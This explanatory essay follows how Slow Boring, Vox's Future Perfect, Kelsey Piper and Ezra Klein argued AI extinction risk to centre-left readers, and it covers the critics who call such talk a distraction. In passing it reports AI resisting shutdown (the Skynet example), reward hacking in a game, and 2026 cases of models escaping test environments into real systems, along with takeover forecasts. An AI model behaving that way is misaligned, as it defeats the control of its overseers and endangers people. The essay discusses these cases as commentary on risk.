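# Slow Boring and the case for taking AI risk seriously among centre-left readers

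## Who brought AI risk to centre-left readers

The journalist Matthew Yglesias has written Slow Boring, a newsletter on American politics and public policy, since November 2020. He usually covers housing, the economy, elections and what the Democratic Party should do about them. Since 2021 he has also occasionally warned his readers that advanced artificial intelligence could be catastrophic for humanity. Largely the same audience has heard this warning from Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox; from Kelsey Piper, who was for years its main writer on AI; and from Ezra Klein, a columnist and podcast host at The New York Times. All three writers have worked at Vox, and they and Future Perfect each have some connection to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find and fund the ways of doing the most good.

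### A politics newsletter and its readers

Yglesias began blogging in 2002 as a philosophy student at Harvard and worked for The American Prospect, The Atlantic and Slate before he, Klein and Melissa Bell founded Vox in 2014. He left in 2020 because he wanted more room to contradict the prevailing views of young college graduates, which he thought often clashed with those of older and working-class people. He is on the market-friendly side of American liberalism: he wants far more homes built, favours free trade, and has accepted with some relish the label "neoliberal", which critics to his left meant as an insult. The newsletter's name comes from the sociologist Max Weber's 1919 description of politics as a slow boring of hard boards.

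Free subscribers to Slow Boring get one or two articles a week. Paying subscribers get everything, usually four columns and a Friday mailbag. A tenth of the proceeds goes to a fund run by GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence behind them. Reletter's *Slow Boring*, an entry in a newsletter directory, puts the paying readership in the tens of thousands. By 2024 Yglesias's three-person business was grossing about $1.4 million a year, according to Chartable's *Matt Yglesias on the election, Substack success and the great unbundling*, the listing for a podcast interview with him.

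It is harder to say who these readers are. In *What we learned from the Slow Boring reader survey*, Yglesias (2024) reported more than 5,000 responses and described the respondents as very well educated, with interesting politics, but he gave a demographic breakdown only for paying subscribers. He acknowledged that the sample was not random but could think of no reason why it should be skewed on the main questions. One possible reason is that people who fill in a newsletter's survey tend to be its keenest readers, so the results probably describe committed readers better than those who skim the free posts. Given the author and his subjects, the typical reader is likely a graduate who follows policy closely, leans Democratic and did not subscribe to read about AI.

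### The claim in plain words

AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans in nearly every intellectual task. Their engineers train such systems rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and training does not reliably produce the goals the engineers intended. AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, remains unsolved. Makers can correct a weak system that has the wrong goals, but a system that outthinks them might prevent the correction. They could also have little time to notice the problem if companies reach recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces its more capable successors. The resulting danger is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

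People can take AI risk seriously without thinking a bad outcome is likely. *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I.* (Yglesias, 2026) begins with the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a senior employee of the AI company Anthropic, who believed that a model capable of recursive self-improvement had a "non-trivial chance" of leading to human extinction. Yglesias calls it "extremely normal and intuitive" to think that a superior non-human intelligence would be dangerous, whether alien or machine. Most of the disagreement is about whether and when anyone will build such a machine, which this intuition does not settle.

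AI safety research and advocacy mainly concerns catastrophic failure or misuse of advanced AI, while AI ethics mainly concerns present harms such as bias, surveillance and labour exploitation. Some people on the left make the "distraction argument", that talk of extinction draws attention and policy effort away from those present harms. Others, whether or not they like the industry, see AI as one more technology and doubt that superintelligence is coming. Yglesias named them "normalizers" in 2024.

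### Future Perfect

Vox launched Future Perfect on 15 October 2018. In *Future Perfect*, a 2019 talk to effective altruists, Piper traced the idea to the years when Klein and his colleague Dylan Matthews covered the minutiae of Senate procedure for The Washington Post. Matthews would ask whether any of it was important, and Klein would reply that if they covered what was important, they would write about nothing except malaria. When the Rockefeller Foundation offered to fund journalism that stood back from the news cycle, the two men seized the opportunity. Piper described both of them, and herself, as effective altruists.

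Matthews led Future Perfect with an editor, Elbert Ventura, and Piper joined as a staff writer. They covered global poverty, factory farming, pandemics, philanthropy and AI. Matthews said in Nieman Lab's *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018) that such topics mattered a great deal to people but got too little room in traditional news sections. Piper said the section would assume its readers cared about the most important questions in the world, just as a sports page assumes its readers care about sport. She also insisted on some distance from the effective altruism movement. The section would recommend GiveWell as long as GiveWell deserved it, but if the organization turned out to be buying yachts by fraud, the section would cover that in detail.

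The Rockefeller Foundation gave Vox's Future Perfect $380,000 over 14 months. The EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, lists later donors as James McClave (2020), Animal Charity Evaluators (2020–2021) and the BEMC Foundation (2021–2023). InfluenceWatch, a website that tracks donors to media and advocacy groups, records a further $200,000 in August 2022 from Building a Stronger Future, the family foundation of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. Vox also earned advertising money from the articles. In 2019 Piper said that Future Perfect would probably not take money directly from Open Philanthropy, a large effective altruist funder, because readers, and possibly the writers themselves, would then doubt that the writers could speak freely. She also said that Vox had planned to keep the writers even without grants, but would probably then have steered them towards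 topics that drew more traffic, such as AI.

The section's main statement on AI was Piper's "The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity". She discussed the writing process in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), a podcast episode from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good. The article runs to more than 5,000 words and took several weeks to write and several more to revise. Her editor started by listing ten questions that a smart person would ask if they had heard of the worry and nothing else, such as whether AI can really get that smart and whether we couldn't just turn it off. Piper also wanted to address the objection that people in Silicon Valley had talked themselves into believing that Silicon Valley would save or destroy the world. She answered that many of the worried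 researchers worked in universities, and that in polls people in Silicon Valley were less concerned than the general public.

Piper also made her case without relying on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Earlier presentations of the argument often depended on one, and Piper herself thought it quite likely. She pointed instead to AI systems that already do things their designers did not want. One cheats at a game by giving itself a high score, and another predicts who should get parole and produces racially disparate results. She argued that using the same techniques in a much more powerful system with a much wider reach would make the failures grow too. This is easier to believe than a hard takeoff, and it treats present and future harms as a single problem. But while a biased parole algorithm is good evidence that training goes wrong,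 it is much weaker evidence that a stronger system would go wrong in a way nobody could repair. Matthews, who had been publicly sceptical, found the argument compelling and said on Twitter that he had changed his mind. Piper suspected that he had never disagreed as much as he seemed to.

She did not expect much from any single article, because hardly any complicated idea, she told Wiblin, sticks with a reader after 2,000 words on it. She hoped to change how friends and family react when a young researcher tells them about a career in AI safety. They might say it sounds important, or they might think of a "weird Silicon Valley, apocalypse cult thing", and she thought the difference affected what people chose to do. Beyond that, she was unsure how much there was to gain.

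She also saw ways the coverage could do harm. If journalists made AI sound like the most powerful thing ever invented, companies and governments might race to build it, so she tried to write about it in as "un-sexy" a way as she could. In the 2019 talk she described another worry that effective altruists had at the time. The public might come to believe simply that tech companies are about to do something stupid and need regulating, when the truth might be that anyone who builds advanced AI, including a government or a nonprofit, will run into technical problems that even cautious rules would not solve. People who believed the simple story might then back the wrong measures and use up public goodwill on them.

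She also had few ways to measure success. Popular Future Perfect articles reached millions of people, about 10,000 people read nearly everything, and AI articles did "pretty well". The only result she could put a figure on was about $250,000 in donations that people made through GiveWell in 2018 and credited to Vox, some of it probably from before the section existed. For AI, she could describe only the effects she hoped for.

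### How the subject reached Yglesias

Yglesias worked at Vox through Future Perfect's first two years, but his account of his own interest in AI risk begins later. He had started The Weeds, a policy podcast, at Vox with Klein and Sarah Kliff in 2015, and was still a host in March 2021, when he invited Piper on to make the case for caring about AI safety in an episode called "An A.I. wrote this title". Soon afterwards he talked with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, about why Karnofsky had turned to AI. Yglesias had known Karnofsky for years and writes that he had always taken him very seriously.

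Readers seem to have accepted the warning about AI risk in good part because they trusted the writers. Most people form their views on technical matters this way, and that does not count against the views. But a reader who has seen the warning in Vox, The New York Times and Slow Boring has not seen three independent assessments of it, because the writers were colleagues and drew on the same small community of researchers. Piper, at least, thought this was how it should be. She told Wiblin and Harris that she would not expect much good from a newspaper's AI desk unless the paper hired people with a background in effective altruism.

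Klein interviewed Karnofsky too, on his New York Times podcast. He begins *Ezra Klein Interviews Holden Karnofsky* by contrasting the side of effective altruism that funds cheap, tested ways of saving lives with the side that worries about "much more speculative threats" such as killer AI. He traces that worry to longtermism, the view that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. If those people count, even a slightly better chance that they will exist is worth a great deal. This argument for taking AI risk seriously is stranger than Piper's and easier for a sceptic to reject.

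By March 2023 Klein was no longer writing about AI risk as a detached observer. His column "This Changes Everything" told Times readers about a survey in which the median AI expert saw a 10 percent chance that humanity would lose control of advanced AI, resulting in extinction or something comparably permanent. He argued that society had to either adapt much faster or slow the technology down. Since then he has mostly covered the subject in long interviews. In March 2025 he asked Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden White House on AI, how ready the government was for human-level systems. That October he interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Like his listeners, Klein knows Washington better than machine learning, and he presses his guests to explain their reasons.

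### Where they are now

The group has left Vox, but its members remain fairly close. Piper moved in 2025 to The Argument, an online magazine. Slow Boring carries the magazine's podcast for its own subscribers, and its editor, Kate Crawford, who is married to Yglesias, is the magazine's chief of staff. Piper still writes about AI companies. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an October post in Mowshowitz's widely read AI newsletter, has a section on her work headed "Kelsey Piper Goes Inside Anthropic". Matthews left Vox in December 2025 for Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, where he works mainly on its Abundance and Growth fund rather than on AI. Karnofsky went to Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he said humanity was handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible,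 but he gave roughly even odds of things going well even if it stayed that reckless.

Yglesias says that he has "dabbled" in AI since 2021 while resisting the urge to let it take over his writing, and that he has talked regularly with people in the field since before ChatGPT came out. When Coxon resigned in September 2026, Yglesias at first thought little of it because he already knew that AI companies were full of employees who believed their work might kill everyone. After the resignation became a national story, he wrote a column explaining to AI safety veterans why everyone else had been so surprised.

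## How Yglesias argues that AI could be catastrophic

In April 2022, Yglesias used *The Terminator* to explain AI alignment to people who would never read a book about it. In the film, an American military AI called Skynet starts a nuclear war to exterminate humanity, then sends an android back in time to kill the mother of the man who will lead the survivors. Most people remember the android, but in Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, Yglesias argued that they should think about Skynet, because the few lines of dialogue that explain its attack are a decent introduction to the alignment problem.

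### Why Skynet attacks

In the Terminator films, the armed forces build Skynet because it can think faster and better than people and can improve itself. For the same reasons, they cannot fully follow its thinking. They give it the job of eliminating threats, and in the first film it decides that all humans are threats. In the sequel, its operators are alarmed by how fast it is learning and try to switch it off. It fights back because it cannot do its job once it is off. A badly specified goal is therefore enough to make a machine dangerous, even if it hates no one. Yglesias concluded that people have to solve the design problem before they build the machine.

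AI safety researchers use the term instrumental convergence for the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to stay switched on and to remove whatever might stop it. Yet many of them dislike the comparison with the *Terminator* films. When Yglesias played a clip from *Terminator 2* on The Weeds in 2021 and asked Piper whether that was for real, she told him that AI risk did not look much like Terminator and that stories about robots with a "deep loathing for humanity" made the subject seem ridiculous. Yglesias took his answer to her from an EA Forum post by a pseudonymous writer, skluug, who claimed no expertise but noted from the film's dialogue that Skynet expresses no loathing and acts only to protect itself. skluug added that advocates who say the danger is nothing like Terminator, and then describe machines wiping out humanity, will leave their listeners confused or suspicious.

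Researchers who think the danger is imaginary dislike the films too. Edward Grefenstette, then at Facebook's AI laboratory, told the BBC that all-powerful, uncontrollable AI was not going to happen, and the BBC compared the films' effect to what *Jaws* did for sharks. Yglesias replied that the BBC had shown only that programs for playing Go or recognising faces are very different from a general intelligence, which nobody disputes. He offered thin evidence that general intelligence might be coming, citing the speed of past progress in computing and some news from the previous fortnight, including a French program that had beaten eight world champions at bridge.

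Matthew Butterick (2026), a lawyer who is suing several AI companies over copyright, makes a better objection in *Big AI to humanity*. He thinks a catastrophe from failed alignment is much more likely than one from a malignant machine, and he finds it plausible that an AI would hack its way out of its container. But he argues that science-fiction scenarios mostly convey fear and do not point towards any realistic change in policy, a problem he calls the "Skynet fallacy". Skynet does suggest the policy of keeping nuclear weapons away from AI, but that answer is too easy. A Slow Boring reader asked in January 2026 why people couldn't just do this.

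Yglesias (2026), in *Why A.I. might kill us*, answered with an analogy to how humans have treated other intelligent animals. He wrote that the most intelligent animals apart from humans are chimpanzees, dolphins and elephants, and that human activity has pushed all of them towards extinction. People mostly did this without malice, for their own reasons, and the animals were not clever enough to fight back effectively. A more intelligent machine with its own reasons for acting could do the same to humans. Yglesias overstates the damage, since several dolphin species remain common, but his argument depends only on the general pattern.

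The analogy with chimpanzees is weaker on where an AI's reasons for acting would come from. AI companies design their models, choose what they learn and test them before release, whereas chimpanzees did none of this with humans. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool will say that it has no purposes of its own to pursue at our expense. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* offers a partial reply, which is that companies want more than a tool and are spending billions of dollars to get "AI employees" that can act independently wherever a human employee can. A system that acts independently for long periods needs something like goals. This leads back to the alignment problem of whether those goals will be the ones its makers intended, which the analogy cannot settle.

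### Why not simply stop?

Yglesias also liked the Terminator films for their politics. In the second film, the heroine, Sarah Connor, destroys the research programme that would have produced Skynet, but the third reveals that she only delayed it. He thought this was realistic because the American, Russian and Chinese militaries are entrenched competitors, and none will give up a powerful technology while the others pursue it. Sabotage would slow one project, and an American ban on AI research would be "unilateral disarmament" that left China to continue the work. He thought the only real way out was to solve the technical problem of building a safe superintelligence.

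This leaves out the possibility of rivals agreeing to stop together. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with people who worry about AI, pointed out that the same reasoning would rule out every arms control treaty, yet countries have signed treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Yglesias's argument shows that one country would be foolish to stop alone, which is the problem a treaty is meant to solve. A treaty on AI would need some way to check for cheating, which may be harder with software than with missiles. The commenter also doubted that China was racing at all, since it was about a year behind and seemed content to copy American advances, but an anonymous comment is poor evidence about Chinese strategy.

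### Why no special philosophy is needed

Effective altruists often presented AI risk as a consequence of longtermism, and Yglesias said he had too. He changed his mind in August 2022 after reading the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. In Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, he noted that the people most worried about AI expected the catastrophe within 20 to 40 years. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher with effective altruist funding, had a median estimate of 2040 for the arrival of transformative AI. She also thought AI companies' current methods would probably lead to an AI takeover without specific countermeasures. If that is true, it matters to everyone, including people who care only about their family, their town or the welfare of fish.

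Yglesias asked readers to imagine that someone working on a bed-net programme discovers a new malaria parasite that is very likely to wipe out humanity within the lifetime of people now living. The discoverer would have to convince the world that the parasite exists, but nobody would first need to accept the theory of charity that had led the discoverer to bed nets. Similarly, he argued, the claim that AI may soon kill everyone is very controversial, but saying that we should try hard to prevent this adds no further controversy.

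Yglesias contrasted this with a case in which longtermism does make a difference. Suppose climate change has a 0.001 percent chance of causing human extinction, and killing half of humanity would cut that to 0.0001 percent. With 8 billion people alive, this would kill 4 billion for certain and lower the chance of extinction by 0.0009 percentage points, or nine in a million. It would save lives on balance only if extinction meant the loss of more than about 440 trillion lives, which is 4 billion divided by nine millionths. Only someone who counts an enormous number of future people could reach that figure. Yglesias's own illustration of what extinction might prevent, hundreds of billions of people living over the next 10,000 years, is roughly a thousand times too small.

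A 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next few decades would mean 400 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people already alive. If the chance were 0.001 percent, as in the climate example, the expected toll would be 80,000. Yglesias's point is that only the probability differs between the two cases, while the moral view stays the same. His argument is therefore only as reliable as the 5 percent estimate, which nobody can measure the way an insurer measures the risk of fire.

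Many people who work on AI risk care mainly about future generations, whatever Yglesias says about their motives. That doesn't weaken his argument, because there can be more than one good reason for the same conclusion. The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a more serious problem. He tested whether concern for living people is enough to put existential risk ahead of other good causes, and concluded that one has to count future people too. Even if a risk is very large, spending more on it can be a poor use of money if the spending barely reduces it.

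Yglesias replied that the whole idea of prioritising is "a little bit fake". He said he did nearly everything he could about AI risk, which was very little, because writing about it every week would only bore people. He wrote more about pandemics because he had specific policies to recommend there. He added that the new money for catastrophic risks had come on top of global health funding rather than replacing it, and that he had never seen anyone claim to be $75 million short of a plan that would probably avert extinction.

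This is a good answer for a columnist, but it is weak for a foundation with a fixed budget or a graduate choosing a career. If a malaria charity can save a life for $5,000, it can save 15,000 people with $75 million. To do as well for people alive today, AI safety researchers with the same money would have to cut the chance of extinction by about two in a million. That is a tiny reduction, so Lifland may well be wrong that AI safety comes out ahead only if future people are counted. But knowing this would require an estimate of how much the research helps, which Yglesias's parasite example doesn't provide.

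### Who disagrees with whom

In *What the AI debate is really about*, Yglesias (2024) argued that the real dividing line is doubt about superintelligence. He objected to dividing people into "doomers" and "optimists". Few people who raise safety concerns think humanity is doomed, he argued, just as people who want to regulate power stations are not "electricity doomers". Most of their opponents, whom he calls normalizers, are not especially optimistic about AI. They see it as the latest product of the Silicon Valley hype cycle and have the same arguments about it that they had about cryptocurrency and social media, with some worrying about bias or monopoly and others hoping to get rich.

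He returned to the point two years later, after the economist Tyler Cowen had challenged people who worry about AI to turn their fears into investment advice. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* (2026), Yglesias reported that the advice he had received from them was mostly bullish, such as to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. He described their thesis as the claim that AI's capabilities will accelerate in a transformative way, and that this has a "nontrivial chance" of leading to human extinction. An investor who accepts the first part would buy shares, whatever he thinks of the second. Yglesias admitted it was "a little embarrassing" that the safety view was not easier to tell apart from optimism.

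Dividing people by whether they believe in superintelligence therefore puts Yudkowsky on the same side as an entrepreneur who expects it to cure every disease. They disagree about whether anyone can control such a machine, and that disagreement determines how much regulation the technology needs. The division has also become less useful for describing sceptics since 2024. In April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who are probably the best-known sceptics of superintelligence, published an essay called *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they meant something like electricity, which transformed the world over several decades while people kept control of it. They thought the usual idea of superintelligence was incoherent and warned that drastic measures to prevent it could also do harm.

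Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan are normalizers by Yglesias's definition, but they do not treat AI as another cryptocurrency. In their November 2026 essay *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this will lead to superintelligence, and they expect AI's effects to be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by what AI can do. They seem to accept most of the first half of the safety thesis while rejecting the second.

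The economics blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, confirms that Yglesias described the argument accurately. Smith writes that nearly every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. But he has come to doubt that this is the right discussion.

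### Planning for a future nobody can see

Most of what Yglesias wrote about AI in 2025 fit the view that AI is a normal technology. In his May 2025 Slow Boring column, *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, he allowed that progress might stall or end in global doom, but he focused on a third possibility, a "normal" economic transformation with large benefits and costs. He chose it because ordinary policy would affect the outcome most in that case. He pointed out that house fires are a minor problem today only because people set up fire departments and wrote building codes.

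Yglesias was arguing against Vice President JD Vance, who had told an interviewer that technology tends to make workers more productive without replacing them. Vance cited bank tellers, whose occupation survived the arrival of cash machines, but Yglesias noted that the number of tellers peaked in 2007 and has since fallen by about half. He was more interested in problems that would follow even if everything went well. Payroll taxes finance Social Security and Medicare, the American pension and health programmes for older people, so if wages shrink as a share of the economy, both could run out of money sooner even as the country gets richer. If cars drive themselves, people will put up with longer journeys, and traffic will get worse unless cities charge for using busy roads.

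Yglesias conceded that he had "pulled a bit of a trick", since he had already favoured these policies ten or fifteen years earlier, and said his ideas weren't creative enough. A more serious gap is that none of these measures would make a catastrophe less likely. He made a strong case that politicians should think about AI, and a reader could accept all of it without believing in existential risk.

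By February 2026 he was finding even this sort of planning difficult. Slow Boring's *A.I. progress is giving me writer's block* begins with an article he had meant to write. American schools once had an unusually talented workforce because ambitious women had few other careers open to them, and lost it as other professions let women in. If AI reduces the demand for lawyers and accountants, he reasoned, talented people might go back to teaching. Crawford, his editor, asked whether AI might also make a traditional education less valuable. Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, objected that recruitment would change slowly and AI would keep advancing in the meantime. Yglesias concluded that nearly every medium-term policy question now becomes an argument about where AI is heading.

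Brad DeLong's *Reacting to Matt Yglesias's Confession* summarises the paywalled part of the column. Yglesias did not know whether AI would level off as "just another big-deal invention" or explode into superintelligence. He couldn't find anything concrete to say because the two futures call for such different policies. He thought it might be a golden opportunity to recruit better police officers, or that humans might be about to lose control of the planet.

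DeLong, an economic historian, thought his friend had "half-drunk" the Kool-Aid. The enthusiasm for AI reminded him of the enthusiasm for Bitcoin, though he expected AI to matter far more, and he saw no evidence that society was about to change completely. In his view, the real superintelligence is the knowledge humanity has accumulated since it invented writing, and AI gives people a much better way to search and recombine it. He calls such systems "our tools, not our masters". Each generation since about 1875 has seen a fifth of the economy transformed, and now the same is happening to people who write for a living. The problems of the next decade will matter to those who live through it, he argued, so giving up is "almost surely not rational".

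That last point holds even if DeLong is wrong about AI. A better scheme for recruiting teachers will have been worth having if superintelligence doesn't arrive, and will have done little harm if it arrives and ends human control. A columnist can therefore write for the future in which the policy matters, at least until a policy for one future interferes with a policy for the other.

DeLong's history is less reassuring than he makes it sound. He roughly estimates that technology improved by 25 percent a century in the age of sailing empires, 100 percent a century in the early Industrial Revolution, and 2 percent a year since 1875, which compounds to sevenfold a century. The rate has already jumped several times. People who expect recursive self-improvement predict another jump, this time because tools would start to invent tools. That may not happen, but the historical record is not evidence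 against it.

### Why a resignation convinced people

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and said he was leaving the industry. He wrote that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of competition, not fake. Coxon also said that private companies should not be making such a decision alone. The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than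 10 percent and said that the company did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence.

People in AI safety had been giving such warnings for years. Yglesias argued that the main difference this time was that Coxon had quit. Most people assume that if you thought your work might kill everyone, you would stop doing it. When the heads of AI companies warn of disaster and carry on, listeners conclude that the warning is marketing or a bid for favourable regulation. People believed that Coxon was frightened because he did what they would expect a frightened person to do.

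Yglesias thought recent events had helped as well. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic had each disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, and the OpenAI case, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face, had drawn wide attention. Nathan Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, attributes the reaction mostly to such events. He compares earlier warnings to matches struck for years on damp ground, which dried out in 2026, and adds that fear is the simplest story to sell. The resignation may have been necessary, but the record supports Lambert, because other researchers had already left both companies over safety without causing anything like this reaction.

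Ben Goertzel, a veteran AI researcher, disputes the public account of Coxon's resignation in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He says that Coxon believed in the danger long before he joined either company and that a network of effective altruists helped him publicise his departure. If so, the public was wrong to think that Coxon changed his mind because of something terrible he saw at work. Goertzel accepts that Coxon seems sincere, but a resignation is much better evidence of what someone believes than of whether the belief is true.

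Yglesias then turned to the people who had stayed. He explained that fear of AI was a large part of why the modern industry exists. In 2015 Google was almost alone in the field, and OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up as a nonprofit because they did not want one self-interested company to own a dangerous technology. Worried researchers still reason in much the same way, believing that if they stop, someone less careful will get there first. This is the 2022 argument about unilateral disarmament, applied to companies instead of countries. It explains why a sincere person might stay, but its results so far are not encouraging. OpenAI's founders set out to restrain Google and created a rival to it. Some of their colleagues later left to found Anthropic as a more careful company, and now all three are racing each other.

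Yglesias was not sure it would help if everyone with safety concerns quit. He promised advice for those who remain, along with an "order of operations" for preventing a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement. This aim differs from his view in 2022, when he saw no way forward except to solve the technical problem.

Four days earlier he had answered a practical objection to slowing AI down. A reader wanted an international agreement but feared that it would burst the AI bubble and sink the economy. Yglesias replied that people who estimate growth without AI by subtracting data-centre construction forget that the rest of the economy would adjust, as the workers and money now going into AI moved elsewhere. This is probably right over several years, but his own earlier writing gives reason to doubt it in the short run. In *It's time to take AI job loss seriously*, Yglesias (2025) recalled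 that the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 who had a job fell from 80.2 percent in the spring of 2007 to just below 75 percent in the winter of 2009–10, and had recovered only to 77.1 percent four years later.

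## Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many critics on the left say that people who talk about AI causing extinction neglect other harms, such as job loss. Their distraction argument combines three claims: that the danger of extinction is speculative, that talking about it takes attention and policy effort away from harms AI does now, and that the talk helps AI companies, either by making their products sound more powerful than they are or by winning them favourable rules. A person can accept one claim without the others. For example, extinction might be a real danger that companies exploit, or an imaginary one that takes no attention away from other causes.

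### Who makes the argument

The argument became prominent in March 2023, when an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, whose listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks that help people recognise synthetic media, but complained that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, they blamed the harms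 on "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

That June the editors of *Nature* made all three claims under a headline telling people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday. The philosopher Huw Price disagrees with them. His *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes their comparison of the warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" and their view that the image of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

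Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made a fuller case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software, and discrimination in housing and health care. They argued that corporate laboratories publish pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". They thought the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 were toothless and hinted at theoretical threats instead of emphasising real ones.

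Bender and Gebru have both maintained their criticism since. In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), Bender describes the companies as saying "look over here" while they damage the environment and exploit workers. Gebru, who won a Right Livelihood Award in 2026, said in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that company heads market faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to regulate themselves. She said that "what is actually happening is regulatory capture", in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

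Coxon's resignation brought the argument back into the left-wing press. On 14 September 2026, the day Yglesias published his column about it, The Intercept ran *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, in which Lennard (2026) wrote that the choice between apocalypse and redemption "asks us to ignore data centers and AI war machines". Nine days later, The American Prospect ran *AI Safety Needs More Evidence and Less Fruitcake Speculation*. In it, Cooper (2026) found hardly any evidence in the AI safety literature, said that AI safety advocates had "effectively seized control of the policy discussion", and joked that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI wanted government help to set up a cartel. He also cited an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell, who had noticed that people in these circles now consider it rational to proclaim the imminent birth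 of a "Machine God".

Grossman (2026) takes a milder view in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, published in the online magazine Liberal Currents. He accepts that existential risk deserves some attention but objects to people fixating on it. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist*, in the socialist magazine Current Affairs, goes further towards the safety side. It objects to ruthless private companies having the power to cause many kinds of catastrophe, whether or not extinction is among them.

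Most of this criticism targets the idea, the companies and the effective altruists rather than Yglesias, Klein, Piper or Vox. Yglesias's own readers have been harsher on him. One commented under his 2022 column on longtermism that he might as well publish essays on the coming of Zorp the Surveyor, the destroyer whom a cult awaits in the sitcom *Parks and Recreation*.

### Is the danger too speculative?

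Cooper complains that writers on AI safety rely on imaginary scenarios, leave their central terms vague and predict disasters whose probability nobody can realistically estimate. He says that when AI does something impressive, such as solving a very old mathematical problem, they treat all their other ideas as more likely. He is right that a proof does not show that an AI would turn on people, but it does show something about how capable AI is becoming, which is half of the safety argument. His own article begins with AI agents hacking other organisations' systems, as happened in the Hugging Face incident. This is some of the evidence he says is missing, although it falls far short of showing that a model could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

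Price thinks such critics are asking for the wrong amount of evidence. The worse a possible disaster is, he argues, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. The *Challenger* exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. As a very crude standard for AI, Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Even a one in 10 million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths among 8 billion people. Critics who want to dismiss the danger therefore have to show that it is extremely unlikely, not just that nobody knows the probability.

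The trouble with this rule is that anyone can imagine a disaster terrible enough to outweigh a tiny probability. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and that some of the field's leading scientists share the concern. That won't persuade a critic who distrusts those scientists. The rule also gives no guidance on how much attention a risk deserves once people agree to take it seriously, which is most of what Grossman is arguing about.

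Bender is more sceptical than Cooper. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that "AI" is a marketing term for unrelated technologies, from chess programs to protein-folding software, and that grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly. In 2023 she and Hanna compared language models to enormous Magic 8 Balls and denied that they could reason. That denial now looks wrong, as even Cooper's grudging remark about mathematics suggests. Her point about the word may be fair, but the safety argument concerns what particular systems might do, whatever people call them.

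Yglesias asks sceptics to concentrate on their "object-level doubts", meaning doubts about the risk itself, instead of on how odd its believers are. He writes that anyone who devoted a career to superintelligence ten years ago was bound to be eccentric, much like the founders of successful long-shot companies. Cooper's remarks about evidence address the risk, but the line about "strange nerds" under his headline does not, and neither does Grossman's aside that part of the field's culture looks like a sex cult. Yglesias blames such tactics on people who want to prevent any regulation of AI. That description doesn't fit Grossman, who thinks there are proven methods for dealing with disruptive technology and wants governments to use them.

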